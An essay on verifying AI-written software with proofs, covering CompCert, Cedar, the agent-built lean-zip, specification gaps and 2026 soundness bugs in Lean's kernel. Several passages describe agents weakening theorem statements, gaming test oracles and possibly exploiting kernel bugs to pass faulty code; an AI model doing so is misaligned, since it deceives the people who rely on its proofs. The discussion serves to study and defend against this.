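Some of CompCert's code has no proof and doesn't need one. For example, unproved code decides which values to keep in the processor's few registers, and a small proved program checks that no two values needed at the same time share a register. If the check fails, compilation stops. A model could write the unproved part without weakening the theorem.

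Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert with their fuzzer, Csmith. One of the bugs they found involved this expression:

`-1 <= (1 && x)`

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison should be true. CompCert 1.6 confused signed and unsigned numbers and produced code that made the comparison false. Claude's C compiler also confused them 15 years later, when handling `-8u`.

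This bug and five like it were in CompCert's front end, which had no proof. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover such conversions.

CompCert's proof relies on a mathematical description of the processor's instructions, and two other bugs came from an omission in that description. One PowerPC instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but the description left out this limit, so CompCert could produce the instruction with −44,432, which does not fit. The proof was valid for the processor as described, which differed slightly from the real one. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

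Yang and colleagues found no errors in the stages of CompCert that optimise the program, though they found errors in those stages of every other compiler they tested. In early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested that did not produce wrong code from Csmith's test programs.

Later versions of CompCert had bugs for Csmith to find. In a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, a CompCert developer writes that adding the `long long` integer type had left "nasty missing cases" in which the compiler stopped with an internal error. These errors are annoying, but CompCert's correctness theorem allows the compiler to stop without producing code.

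*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, lists three kinds of things that a verified program still depends on: formal descriptions, such as that of the processor; components with no formal description; and the tools that check the proof. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes how the platform's developers deal with these dependencies. They avoid every CompCert extension that lacks a proof, and Rocq rechecks CompCert's proof each time someone builds the compiler from source. CompCert's output still goes through an ordinary linker.

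### Cedar's proved model and tested code

AWS took a less laborious approach with Cedar, the language for access rules that it uses to control agents' tool calls. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of Cedar's engine. One is a short, readable model in Lean, which AWS proved theorems about. The other is the Rust code that customers use, which AWS tests against the model.

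| Part of Cedar | Lines in the Lean model | Lines of Rust in use | How AWS checks the Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and authorizer, which decide requests | 897 | 4,877 | Random comparison with the model |
| Validator, which checks rules for mistakes | 532 | 6,702 | Random comparison with the model |
| Parser, which reads the text of rules | None | 4,114 | Random tests of general properties |

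The theorems show that the model always finishes and that it follows Cedar's basic principles, such as denying any request that a rule forbids.

The proofs and the tests found different bugs. Writing the proofs exposed four in the validator. One of these could have kept the validator running forever, and testing would have had trouble detecting it. Random testing found 21 more bugs, 10 by comparing the Rust code with the model and 11 by checking general properties, such as whether the parser can read back a rule that Cedar has printed. One comparison revealed a bug in an outside package for reading internet addresses, which AWS eventually replaced with its own.

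By May 2026 AWS was running about 100 million comparisons a night, according to slides by de Moura. AWS releases a new version of Cedar only if the model, proofs and comparisons are all up to date.

Still, the theorems apply to the model, and only tests connect the model to the Rust. By the formula used earlier, 100 million comparisons without a mismatch put the failure rate below about three in 100 million for the kinds of requests that the generator produces. Those tests could miss an exception for one account number that was added only to the Rust. AWS's fuzzer favours inputs that reach code it has not yet run, so it is more likely than random guessing to find such an exception, but it could also miss it.

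Disselkoen and colleagues considered two ways to close this gap. The first was to write the whole engine in Lean and ship the C code that Lean generates. But few programmers know Lean, and because C does not prevent memory errors, a bug in Lean's compiler could have become a security flaw. The second was to prove the Rust code correct directly, but in 2024 the tools for this could not handle much of Rust's standard library.

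Those tools have improved. Microsoft is verifying the Rust version of its cryptographic library SymCrypt by translating it automatically into Lean. According to de Moura's slides, Son Ho, one of the engineers, said the team was verifying code faster than it could write it.

Even if the Rust code were completely proved correct, Cedar could still allow an action that a rule was written to forbid. If Cedar hits an error while evaluating a rule, such as a misspelled field name, it ignores that rule. Suppose a bank has one rule that permits payments and another that forbids those above $1,000, but the second rule misspells "amount" as "amuont". Cedar ignores the second rule and allows a payment of $40,000. The theorem about forbidding rules still holds, because it covers only rules that apply. AWS addresses this with the validator, which would catch the misspelling if the bank runs it.

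### lean-zip, a library that agents wrote and proved

In CompCert and Cedar, people wrote the proofs. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had AI agents write both the code and the proofs for lean-zip, a new version of the very widely used compression library zlib. De Moura writes that the agents used Claude, which had no special training in theorem proving, and worked with very little human guidance. According to AI Engineer (2026), the work took about a week and produced 32,000 lines of proof.

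The work had four steps:

1. The agents wrote a readable version of zlib in Lean, including Deflate, the compression method at its core.
2. They ran zlib's existing tests on it, and it passed.
3. They stated its main properties as theorems and proved them.
4. They began a faster version, to be proved equivalent to the first. This was unfinished when de Moura wrote.

The main theorem concerns a round trip. For any data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gibibyte) and any compression level:

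decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The size limit comes from how the agents built the proof. They gave some functions a fixed number of steps, which makes it easier to prove that a function finishes, and chose a size limit small enough for those steps to suffice. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. By June the Lean project was presenting a revised theorem in which the caller sets the maximum output size and the round trip works for any data within that maximum.

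The limit is harmless for most users, but it was easy to omit when describing the result. De Moura's slides for a March talk, *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), describe the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." AI Engineer points out that the plain-language requirement, that decompressing compressed data should return the original, does not mention a limit either. Anyone relying on a proof therefore has to read the formal statement.

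### 105,823,818 fuzzing runs

In April a blogger tried to break lean-zip and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on To Proof Maintenance & Beyond! The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent doing the testing would not learn the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect memory errors and undefined behaviour. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib.

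| Part of the program | Covered by lean-zip's theorems? | Result of 105,823,818 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Compression and decompression | Yes | No memory errors |
| Archive parser, which reads ZIP files | No | Crash when a file claims an enormous size |
| Lean's runtime | No | Memory overflow |

The parser crashed because it requested as much memory as the ZIP file's recorded content size, without comparing that figure with the size of the file itself. A 156-byte file with a recorded content size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first.

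The overflow was more serious because it affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. When a program allocates an array, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size for its own records. If the requested size was close to the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped to a small number, and the runtime set aside about 23 bytes for an array of more than 18 billion billion bytes. Data read into the array could then overwrite other memory. Lean's developers fixed the bug quickly.

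The blogger's title is unfair to Lean, since neither bug contradicts anything Lean had proved. But people run the whole program, and an attacker could exploit a flaw in any part of it. A payment gate written in Lean would have depended on the same runtime.

The clean result for the compression code is also weaker evidence for the theorem than it looks, because the tools checked for memory errors, and Lean's language rules prevent most of these with or without a proof. Claude's analysis, made without information about the theorems, attributed the result to Lean's type system. A round-trip theorem rules out a different failure, in which a decompressed file differs from the original.

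### Two functions that copy their input

The round-trip theorem has a gap that no amount of fuzzing would reveal. Suppose both functions simply copy their input:

compress(data, level) = data

decompress(data) = data

Then decompress(compress(data, level)) = data for data of any size. These functions satisfy the theorem, but they compress nothing, and no other program could read their output as a zlib file.

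lean-zip is a real compressor, as its passing zlib's tests shows. But that evidence comes from the tests and from reading the code, and the round-trip theorem adds nothing to it. A specification that excluded the copying functions would need further statements, and each one leaves something else open.

| Statement added to the specification | What could still satisfy everything so far |
|---|---|
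| Decompressing compressed data returns the original | Two functions that copy their input |
| The compressor always produces valid zlib data | A decompressor that misreads files from other compressors |
| The decompressor reads every valid file as the standard prescribes | A decompressor that returns an attacker's data when it gets an invalid file |
| The decompressor rejects every invalid file | A compressor that never makes anything smaller |

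Writing a formal specification of a data format is a large task in itself. Senjak (2018) specified Deflate in Coq because the published standard is hard to read and easy to misunderstand. Deflate allows many compressed versions of the same data, so the specification has to describe all the valid ones. Nobody can prove such a specification correct, because the only thing to compare it with is a standard written in English.

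Size is awkward for another reason. It would be natural to require the output to be shorter than the input, but no reversible compressor can achieve this for every input. There are 2^n different inputs of n bits, but the number of shorter outputs is only

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1

No lossless compressor can shorten every input, because at least two inputs would then share an output and the decompressor could not tell which one to return. It is possible to prove that the output is never much longer than the input, but how well the compressor does on ordinary files has to be measured.

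Other theorems have similar gaps. A proof that a gate refuses every payment above $1,000 would also hold for a gate that refuses everything. ImperialViolet describes a program in Lean that reads files in Zstandard, a newer compression format. Its author had models prove four properties of a table that the program builds, including that every entry leads to a valid next entry. The theorem applies only if the function that builds the table produces one, so a function that never did would satisfy it. Such a function would fail the author's tests, which use three sample tables from the standard.

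### When a proof excludes a hidden exception

A property missing from the specification does more harm if somebody exploits the gap. The round-trip theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, but an attacker would send files made some other way. A decompressor could treat one such file differently and still satisfy the theorem, as long as the compressor never produces that file.

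The proof for the payment gate ruled out the exempt account because the specification covered every account. If the specification had been "refuse payments above $1,000 from ordinary accounts", and the code had defined which accounts were ordinary, the code would have passed with the exemption in it.

De Moura suggests a stronger kind of specification: a slow, simple program that is obviously correct. A model then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same output:

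fast(x) = simple(x) for every x

A proof that the fast program always gives the same output as the simple one rules out exceptions in the fast program's output alone. An attacker would have to put the exception in the simple program, which is short enough for people to read. The fourth step of lean-zip uses this approach, and Cedar uses it with tests instead of a proof.

Two programs with equal outputs can still behave differently. De Moura's example is a cryptographic library whose running time depends slightly on the secret key, so an attacker can work out the key by measuring the time. A proof about outputs would not reveal this, so the specification has to require constant running time, and the proof has to use a description of the computer that includes time.

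### How well models write verified code

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) asked models to write a program for each of 12,504 formal specifications and prove that the program met it. "Vericoding" is a play on "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want in plain English and often don't read the code the model writes.

| Language | Specifications | Success rate in September 2025 |
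|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Rust, with the tool Verus | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The problems differ between languages, so the rates are only roughly comparable. Dafny also has an automatic solver that does much of the proving, while in Lean the model has to supply more of the proof. The best result on an older test that involved only Dafny proofs had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

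These figures are more than a year old, and later results suggest the rate for Lean would now be much higher. ImperialViolet reported in July 2026 that several models could prove the four properties of the Zstandard table in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. Around the first week of September, Anthropic finished formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, says this "hardly caused a stir".

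Larger software proofs have needed more help from people. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist, used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. The borrow checker decides whether a program uses references to data safely, so it is itself an executor. The proof has 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but Sergey had to find the new strategies, and the part about function calls took two days.

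A fully verified compiler for a major product is still a goal. AWS has about 200,000 lines of Lean towards one for its AI chip, Trainium, whose instruction set changes several times a week. Google's engineers are building a tool that lets programmers or agents write a Lean specification next to each piece of unsafe Rust and prove that the code meets it. Bun, which has 13,000 unsafe blocks, would be an obvious candidate for this tool.

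Proofs also have practical drawbacks. The Zstandard program is 10 times slower than the standard one, and the models had to rewrite some of its code to make the proof manageable. ImperialViolet warns that the effort of proving may scale badly to larger systems.

### Who writes the specification and who reads it

The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a division of labour in which a person writes the specification, the AI writes the program and the proof, and a small checker accepts or rejects them. In practice, models now draft specifications too. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that Claude wrote the theorem statements, key definitions and proofs for a project on a cryptographic protocol, using a published paper as its reference.

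Succinct told Claude never to change a definition or a theorem statement without explicit instructions. The rule is sensible because an agent that cannot prove a theorem could weaken it instead. A weakened theorem would be harder to spot than the stubs Claude wrote for Bun, because the checker would accept its proof.

People therefore have to read the statements, but this is far less reading than an ordinary review requires. *Why Lean?* (chihchengliang, 2026) cites an estimate that 95% to 99% of a Lean project needs no human review if the reader trusts Lean's checker and its main library of mathematics. For a 32,000-line project, like the proofs in lean-zip, that would leave 320 to 1,600 lines. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer could finish in a day, although formal definitions are slower to read than code.

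The reader also has to understand the specifications. In an online discussion of de Moura's essay, one programmer describes specifications that people had models write in TLA+, a language for describing systems. A typical one defined a request as valid if P or Q is true, then proved that a request is invalid if neither is, which only repeats the definition. The programmer had seen only people who already knew TLA+ avoid this mistake. Another programmer let an agent write a specification and ended up with "no idea what I'm looking at".

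Experts also miss errors. A research group that re-verified Rabia, a protocol that lets several computers agree on a result, found an inconsistency in the earlier formal verification that two tools had not caught.

It is useful to test a specification before trusting a proof that an executor meets it. A reviewer can write deliberately bad programs, such as a gate that refuses everything or a compressor that copies its input, and check whether they satisfy the specification. Models could easily produce such programs, but the bank would still have to decide which of them are bad.

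### De Moura's case and the replies

De Moura argues that AI now produces code faster than people can review it, and that proof is the only check that can keep up. An attacker can study a test suite and plant a flaw that the tests miss. A formal specification defines what "correct" means independently of the AI that wrote the code. He adds that the company selling the AI should not also supply the verification tools, because it would have a conflict of interest.

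He has a personal interest as Lean's creator, and some of his claims go too far. An agent can game the statement being proved, as the copying functions show, so his claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" is right only about the proof itself. He also predicted, as Lattner did, that Claude's C compiler would not generalise beyond its tests, but Regehr's results count against that.

De Moura writes that if each component has a proof against a shared specification, the whole is "guaranteed correct by construction". The strongest reply in the discussion comes from a programmer who says that combining proven components is one of the most common ways verified software fails, because two components can each meet their own specification and together break a property that neither specification includes.

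The payment gate shows how this could happen. Suppose the bank proves that the gate refuses every payment above $1,000, and that another component resends each approved payment until it gets a confirmation. Both proofs are valid, but if a confirmation gets lost, the bank pays a $900 invoice twice. A second commenter suggested that de Moura may have meant a specification of the whole system, which every component refers to. That would prevent the double payment, but only if someone had written into the specification that the bank pays each invoice at most once.

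## Trust in the proof checker and the compiler beneath it

A proof that the payment gate refuses every payment above $1,000 is only as reliable as the program that checked it. In 2026, people used AI models to find faults in one of the most widely used proof checkers.

### A large program searches and a small one checks

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Similarly, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes many attempts, but one multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 do.

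Proof systems such as Lean and Rocq are built around this difference. Tactics (programs that construct proofs) and AI models can search by any method, as long as they produce a complete proof in Lean's logical language. A small separate program, the kernel, then checks every step. Peano Lab's teaching text, *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, describes this division as "the tactic engine proposes; the kernel disposes". An agent and its payment gate divide the work in the same way.

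The language Dafny has no small kernel to recheck its automatic solver's results, so a bug in the solver could let a false result through. In a slide, the Lean project calls Dafny's trusted computing base "vast".

The largest proofs are too long for people to check without a kernel. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a post by the security company Trail of Bits. At 300 lines an hour, one reviewer would need more than 20 years to read it.

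Even if the statement is right and Lean accepts the proof, the result still depends on several other things.

| Trusted part | When a result depends on it |
|---|---|
| The kernel | Always |
| Axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof | When the proof uses them |
| Lean's compiler and runtime | When a proof uses the output of compiled code, or when people run the program it is about |
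| The C++ compiler that built the kernel, the operating system and the processor | Whenever the kernel runs |

Lean can list the axioms that any theorem depends on. Three axioms are common in ordinary mathematics. Another, `sorryAx`, marks a gap in a proof, and Lean's manual warns that it can be used to prove anything.

### A contradiction from one slice of text

Some proofs require a huge calculation, such as checking every entry in a large table. The kernel can do this step by step, but slowly. The `native_decide` tactic instead compiles the calculation, runs it at full speed, and adds the answer as an axiom.

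Until February 2026, one general axiom covered all such results, and the kernel itself called the compiled code. Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* that the kernel would no longer do this. The tactic now runs the calculation and records each result as a separate axiom, which appears in the theorem's list of axioms.

In September, Trail of Bits reported a fault that shows why the listing matters. Lean has two versions of a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. One is a logical definition, which proofs use, and the other is faster compiled code. Asked for a one-byte piece at an astronomically large position, the logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. The false proof went as follows:

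1. Lean's ordinary evaluation proves that the piece is empty.
2. Native evaluation establishes that the same piece contains text.
3. It follows that an empty string equals a non-empty one, which is a contradiction.
4. Anything follows from a contradiction. If A is true, then "A or B" is true for any statement B. If A is also false, B has to be true.

Trail of Bits chose Fermat's Last Theorem as B, and Lean's editor marked the tiny proof as correct. The company had found the mismatch while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6. The mismatch affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

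The kernel worked correctly, since each step it checked was valid given the axioms. The listing for the false theorem included the three usual axioms and a fourth from native evaluation. The fourth axiom indicated that the proof relied on compiled code, which the editor's check marks did not show.

A Lean developer proposed a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about 90 minutes after the report, and the project merged it roughly three hours after the report. Another developer removed the remaining mismatch five days after the report.

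The same kind of mismatch is harder to notice in a program that people run. Suppose the payment gate were written in Lean and used this function. The proof would be about the function's logical definition, but the bank would run the compiled version. The gate could then behave differently from what the theorem states, even though the theorem is true. The axiom listing would show nothing unusual, because it covers only what the proof depends on and leaves out what the compiled program depends on.

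Lean has other pairs like this. According to Lean (2026), the language gained a logical model of floating-point numbers in August, and its developers compared the model with the compiled version on a standard set of test cases. As with Cedar, the agreement between the two versions has been tested but not proved.

### Faults in the kernel itself

The kernel had separate faults in 2026. Exploiting them generally requires a malicious metaprogram, code that runs inside Lean and can give the kernel inputs that ordinary proof files would never contain. Lean's guidance therefore distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from attempts to mislead. For attempts to mislead, it recommends *Comparator*, a tool that exports the finished proof and rechecks it outside the process that produced it.

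| Date in 2026 | Who found the fault | Could it fool Comparator? |
|---|---|---|
| January | James Hanson | No |
| July 22 (fix released) | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | No |
| July 28 (fix released) | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Yes |
| August 10 (fixes released) | Three more faults, finders not named in the release notes | One of the three could |

*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) describes the January case, in which the kernel accepted a negative value as a natural number and Hanson used the resulting contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault that Hulin found added little danger because, according to Lean (2026), a malicious metaprogram in the same process already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

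Kumar's case was more serious. In July he published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, the claim that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust.

De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes two bugs. Lean's kernel skipped a check on certain parameters that a data type names but never uses. nanoda made that check but failed to verify a type's name elsewhere. The proof used the place that Lean's kernel did not inspect to hold an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after he reported it. The maintainers had repaired nanoda a week earlier.

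The postmortem calls the bugs unrelated. However, VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability catalogue, reports that Lean's own kernel also lacked a check on such names. The two checkers may have had more in common than the postmortem suggests.

The case also shows that even if two checkers rarely fail together by accident, somebody who knows a bug in each can write one proof that triggers both. Lean (2026) notes that this particular kernel bug made such combinations possible. The second checker still made the attack harder by requiring a second bug, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected Kumar's proof.

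Kumar thinks the two bugs came to light so close together by coincidence, but he could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner attributes the timing to models having recently become good enough to find the kernel bug.

Models could also exploit such bugs without anyone asking them to. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an account of a bet on the subject, one bettor argues that companies train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and that such training regularly produces cheating. The concern is reasonable, since Regehr saw agents game weaker test oracles. An agent that found a kernel bug could "prove" that a faulty gate meets its specification without changing the statement that people read.

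Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof systems, so Lean is not unusual in having them. Lean's bugs are public, and its developers fixed them quickly. A small kernel gives people less code to search for bugs, but it does not guarantee that the code is correct.

The August release also made the kernel stop at a fixed limit when checking deeply nested proofs. Previously, it stopped when it ran out of stack memory, so the same proof could pass on one computer and fail on another.

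### Second kernels and verified kernels

A second kernel, nanoda, rechecks Lean's main mathematics library, Mathlib, every day using a list of permitted axioms. Hanson (2026) questioned one entry on that list in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?*, so somebody has to review the checker's settings as well as its code.

The two kernels need separate origins. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is a Lean kernel written in Lean, but he based it directly on the C++ original. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it probably shares some of the original's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". Lean4lean did share the bug behind the false Collatz proof.

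The main benefit of lean4lean is that people can prove theorems about it. *Lean4Lean* (2024) formally describes Lean's logic and reports proofs that parts of the kernel are correct. The work uncovered one soundness bug, which the developers fixed. The part of lean4lean that failed in July was a port of the official code, and its failure shows that a partly verified kernel can still be wrong.

In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented Candle, a version of the proof system HOL Light. Its developers proved that every theorem Candle produces is valid in its logic, and the proof covers the machine code that runs as well as the source code.

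The proof that Candle is sound uses another system, HOL4, so readers have to trust HOL4 instead. The proof also relies on an assumption stronger than Candle's own logic. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so a proof of its soundness always needs some assumption from outside the system.

### Proofs that reach the machine code

Candle could reach the machine code because its developers wrote it in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. The CakeML compiler is also written in CakeML, and its developers compiled it without running an existing compiler on it. Write compile for the compiler as a mathematical function in HOL4, and s for its source code. The argument has three steps:

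1. HOL4 has checked a proof that, for every program the compiler accepts, compile(program) behaves as the program says.
2. HOL4 calculates compile(s) step by step, as part of a proof, and gets a particular sequence of bytes, b.
3. Since s describes the function compile, b behaves like compile.

People call this verified bootstrapping. It addresses Thompson's attack directly, because no existing compiler's output goes into b. A backdoor would have to make HOL4 accept a false proof step, not just insert code. That is possible in principle, because an ordinary compiler built the software HOL4 runs on. The theorem allows the compiled program to stop early if it runs out of memory, so a gate could shut down without violating the theorem.

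The developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel wanted to keep using GCC. In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Myreen and Gerwin Klein checked the binary that GCC had produced from seL4's 9,500 lines of verified C. They used tools to translate the C code and the machine code into a common form, and automatic solvers to show that the two versions matched. The check covered every function in the earlier proof when GCC used moderate optimisation, and most of them at a higher setting.

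This approach, called translation validation, checks one compilation at a time, so nobody has to prove that the compiler is right for every program. It can also expose a backdoor without a second compiler. If GCC added an exempt account to a clean payment gate, the binary would no longer match the meaning of the source, and the proof would fail.

Alive2, a tool that Nuno Lopes, Regehr and colleagues described in 2021, looks for ordinary compiler bugs by using a solver to check whether LLVM's optimisations preserve a program's meaning. They ran it on LLVM's own tests and found 47 new bugs. Alive2 checks loops only up to a set number of repetitions, so it can miss errors that appear later.

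Agents have started to use related techniques. Axon, the agent-written compiler that Rinard tested, combines testing, verification and "credible compilation", according to a notice posted by Levine (2026) in *Paper*. In credible compilation, the compiler produces a proof along with each translation, and a checker uses the proof to accept or reject the translation. As with the unproved parts of CompCert, it doesn't matter whether a model wrote the rest of the compiler.

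| Remedy | Trusted part it removes | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Listing axioms | Unnoticed assumptions in a proof | The kernel and the tool that prints the list |
| Rechecking with an independent kernel | Any single kernel | The exported proof format, and that no proof exploits both kernels |
| Lean4Lean | The parts of its code that the proofs cover | The rest of its code, the kernel that checked the proofs, and Lean's compiler |
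| Candle | Its own kernel and the compiler for it | HOL4, a description of the processor, and the operating system |
| CakeML's verified bootstrapping | The compiler's source and binary | HOL4, a description of the processor, and unproved code for input and output |
| seL4's binary verification | GCC and the linker, for the functions covered | The solvers, a description of the processor, and seL4's assembly code |
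| Translation validation with Alive2 | LLVM's optimiser, within the limits of each check | The solver and the other parts of the compiler |

All of these remedies still require trusting the hardware, and some replace one trusted program with another of the same kind. For example, AWS protects private data with SampCert, a set of random-number samplers that have been proved correct. According to the Lean slides, SampCert's developers wrote their own tool to turn the Lean code into a program instead of using Lean's compiler. People who rely on SampCert must therefore trust that tool instead of the compiler, which is an improvement only if the tool is simpler or better tested.

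### When models write the checkers

The number of public Lean checkers has grown quickly. In February 2026, Breitner's site for comparing them, *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026), listed five, counting all versions of the official kernel as one. By late November it had 36 entries, some of them versions of the same program. The entries were written in languages that included COBOL, Fortran and TeX, a typesetting language. The fastest checked Mathlib in about a minute of processor time, while the official kernel took 34 minutes.

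At least one of them was written entirely by a model. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a kernel that an agent wrote with Claude Code in Vow, a new programming language that Paulo Matos designed for agents. The entry calls the work "100% agentic".

The arena gave the checker 97 invalid proofs. It rejected 84 and declined to judge 11, which is safe, but it accepted the other two. Those two results contradict its description as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts". It also ran out of time on Mathlib, so it cannot yet double-check a large proof.

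A Fortran checker in the arena, nanoclo-fortran, accepted the same two invalid proofs, and four other entries accepted one of them. The 36 entries made 29 wrong acceptances in total, an average of about 0.3 for each of the 97 invalid proofs, but six entries accepted the same one.

Shared code could explain some of this clustering, since the six entries include two pairs whose names suggest it. The proof itself could also contribute, because it may test an especially subtle rule. The arena's pages do not establish how many of the other checkers a model wrote, so the figures do not measure correlated errors among models. They do show that counting checkers overstates the independent evidence.

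Copied code is one cause, and people can often find it by asking where a checker came from. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, for example, identifies its checker as a fork of nanoda. A shared reference is harder to avoid. Breitner says the specification for outside checkers is unclear and there is little to go by except the official kernel. The arena includes 30 cases for which it does not prescribe an answer. An agent that uses the official kernel as its test oracle may therefore copy the kernel's bugs, the same risk as with GCC.

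A perfect score on the arena's tests does not bound a checker's error rate on new proofs, because anyone can download most of the tests and repair a checker until it passes. In November, 27 of the 36 entries accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs. The arena also includes 150 valid proofs, to expose checkers that wrongly reject them. lean4lean rejects all the invalid proofs but also seven valid ones.

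Checkers that are easy to write are still useful, because when any two disagree, people have a specific proof to investigate. Writing the arena's tests exposed problems in both lean4lean and nanoda. If the bank relied on a proof about its gate, it could have several models write checkers from a written description of Lean's logic, without access to the official kernel's code. It could then run them alongside the official kernel and an up-to-date nanoda, and stop if any of them rejected the proof. An extra checker used this way can raise false alarms, but it cannot cause a proof that another checker rejected to be accepted.
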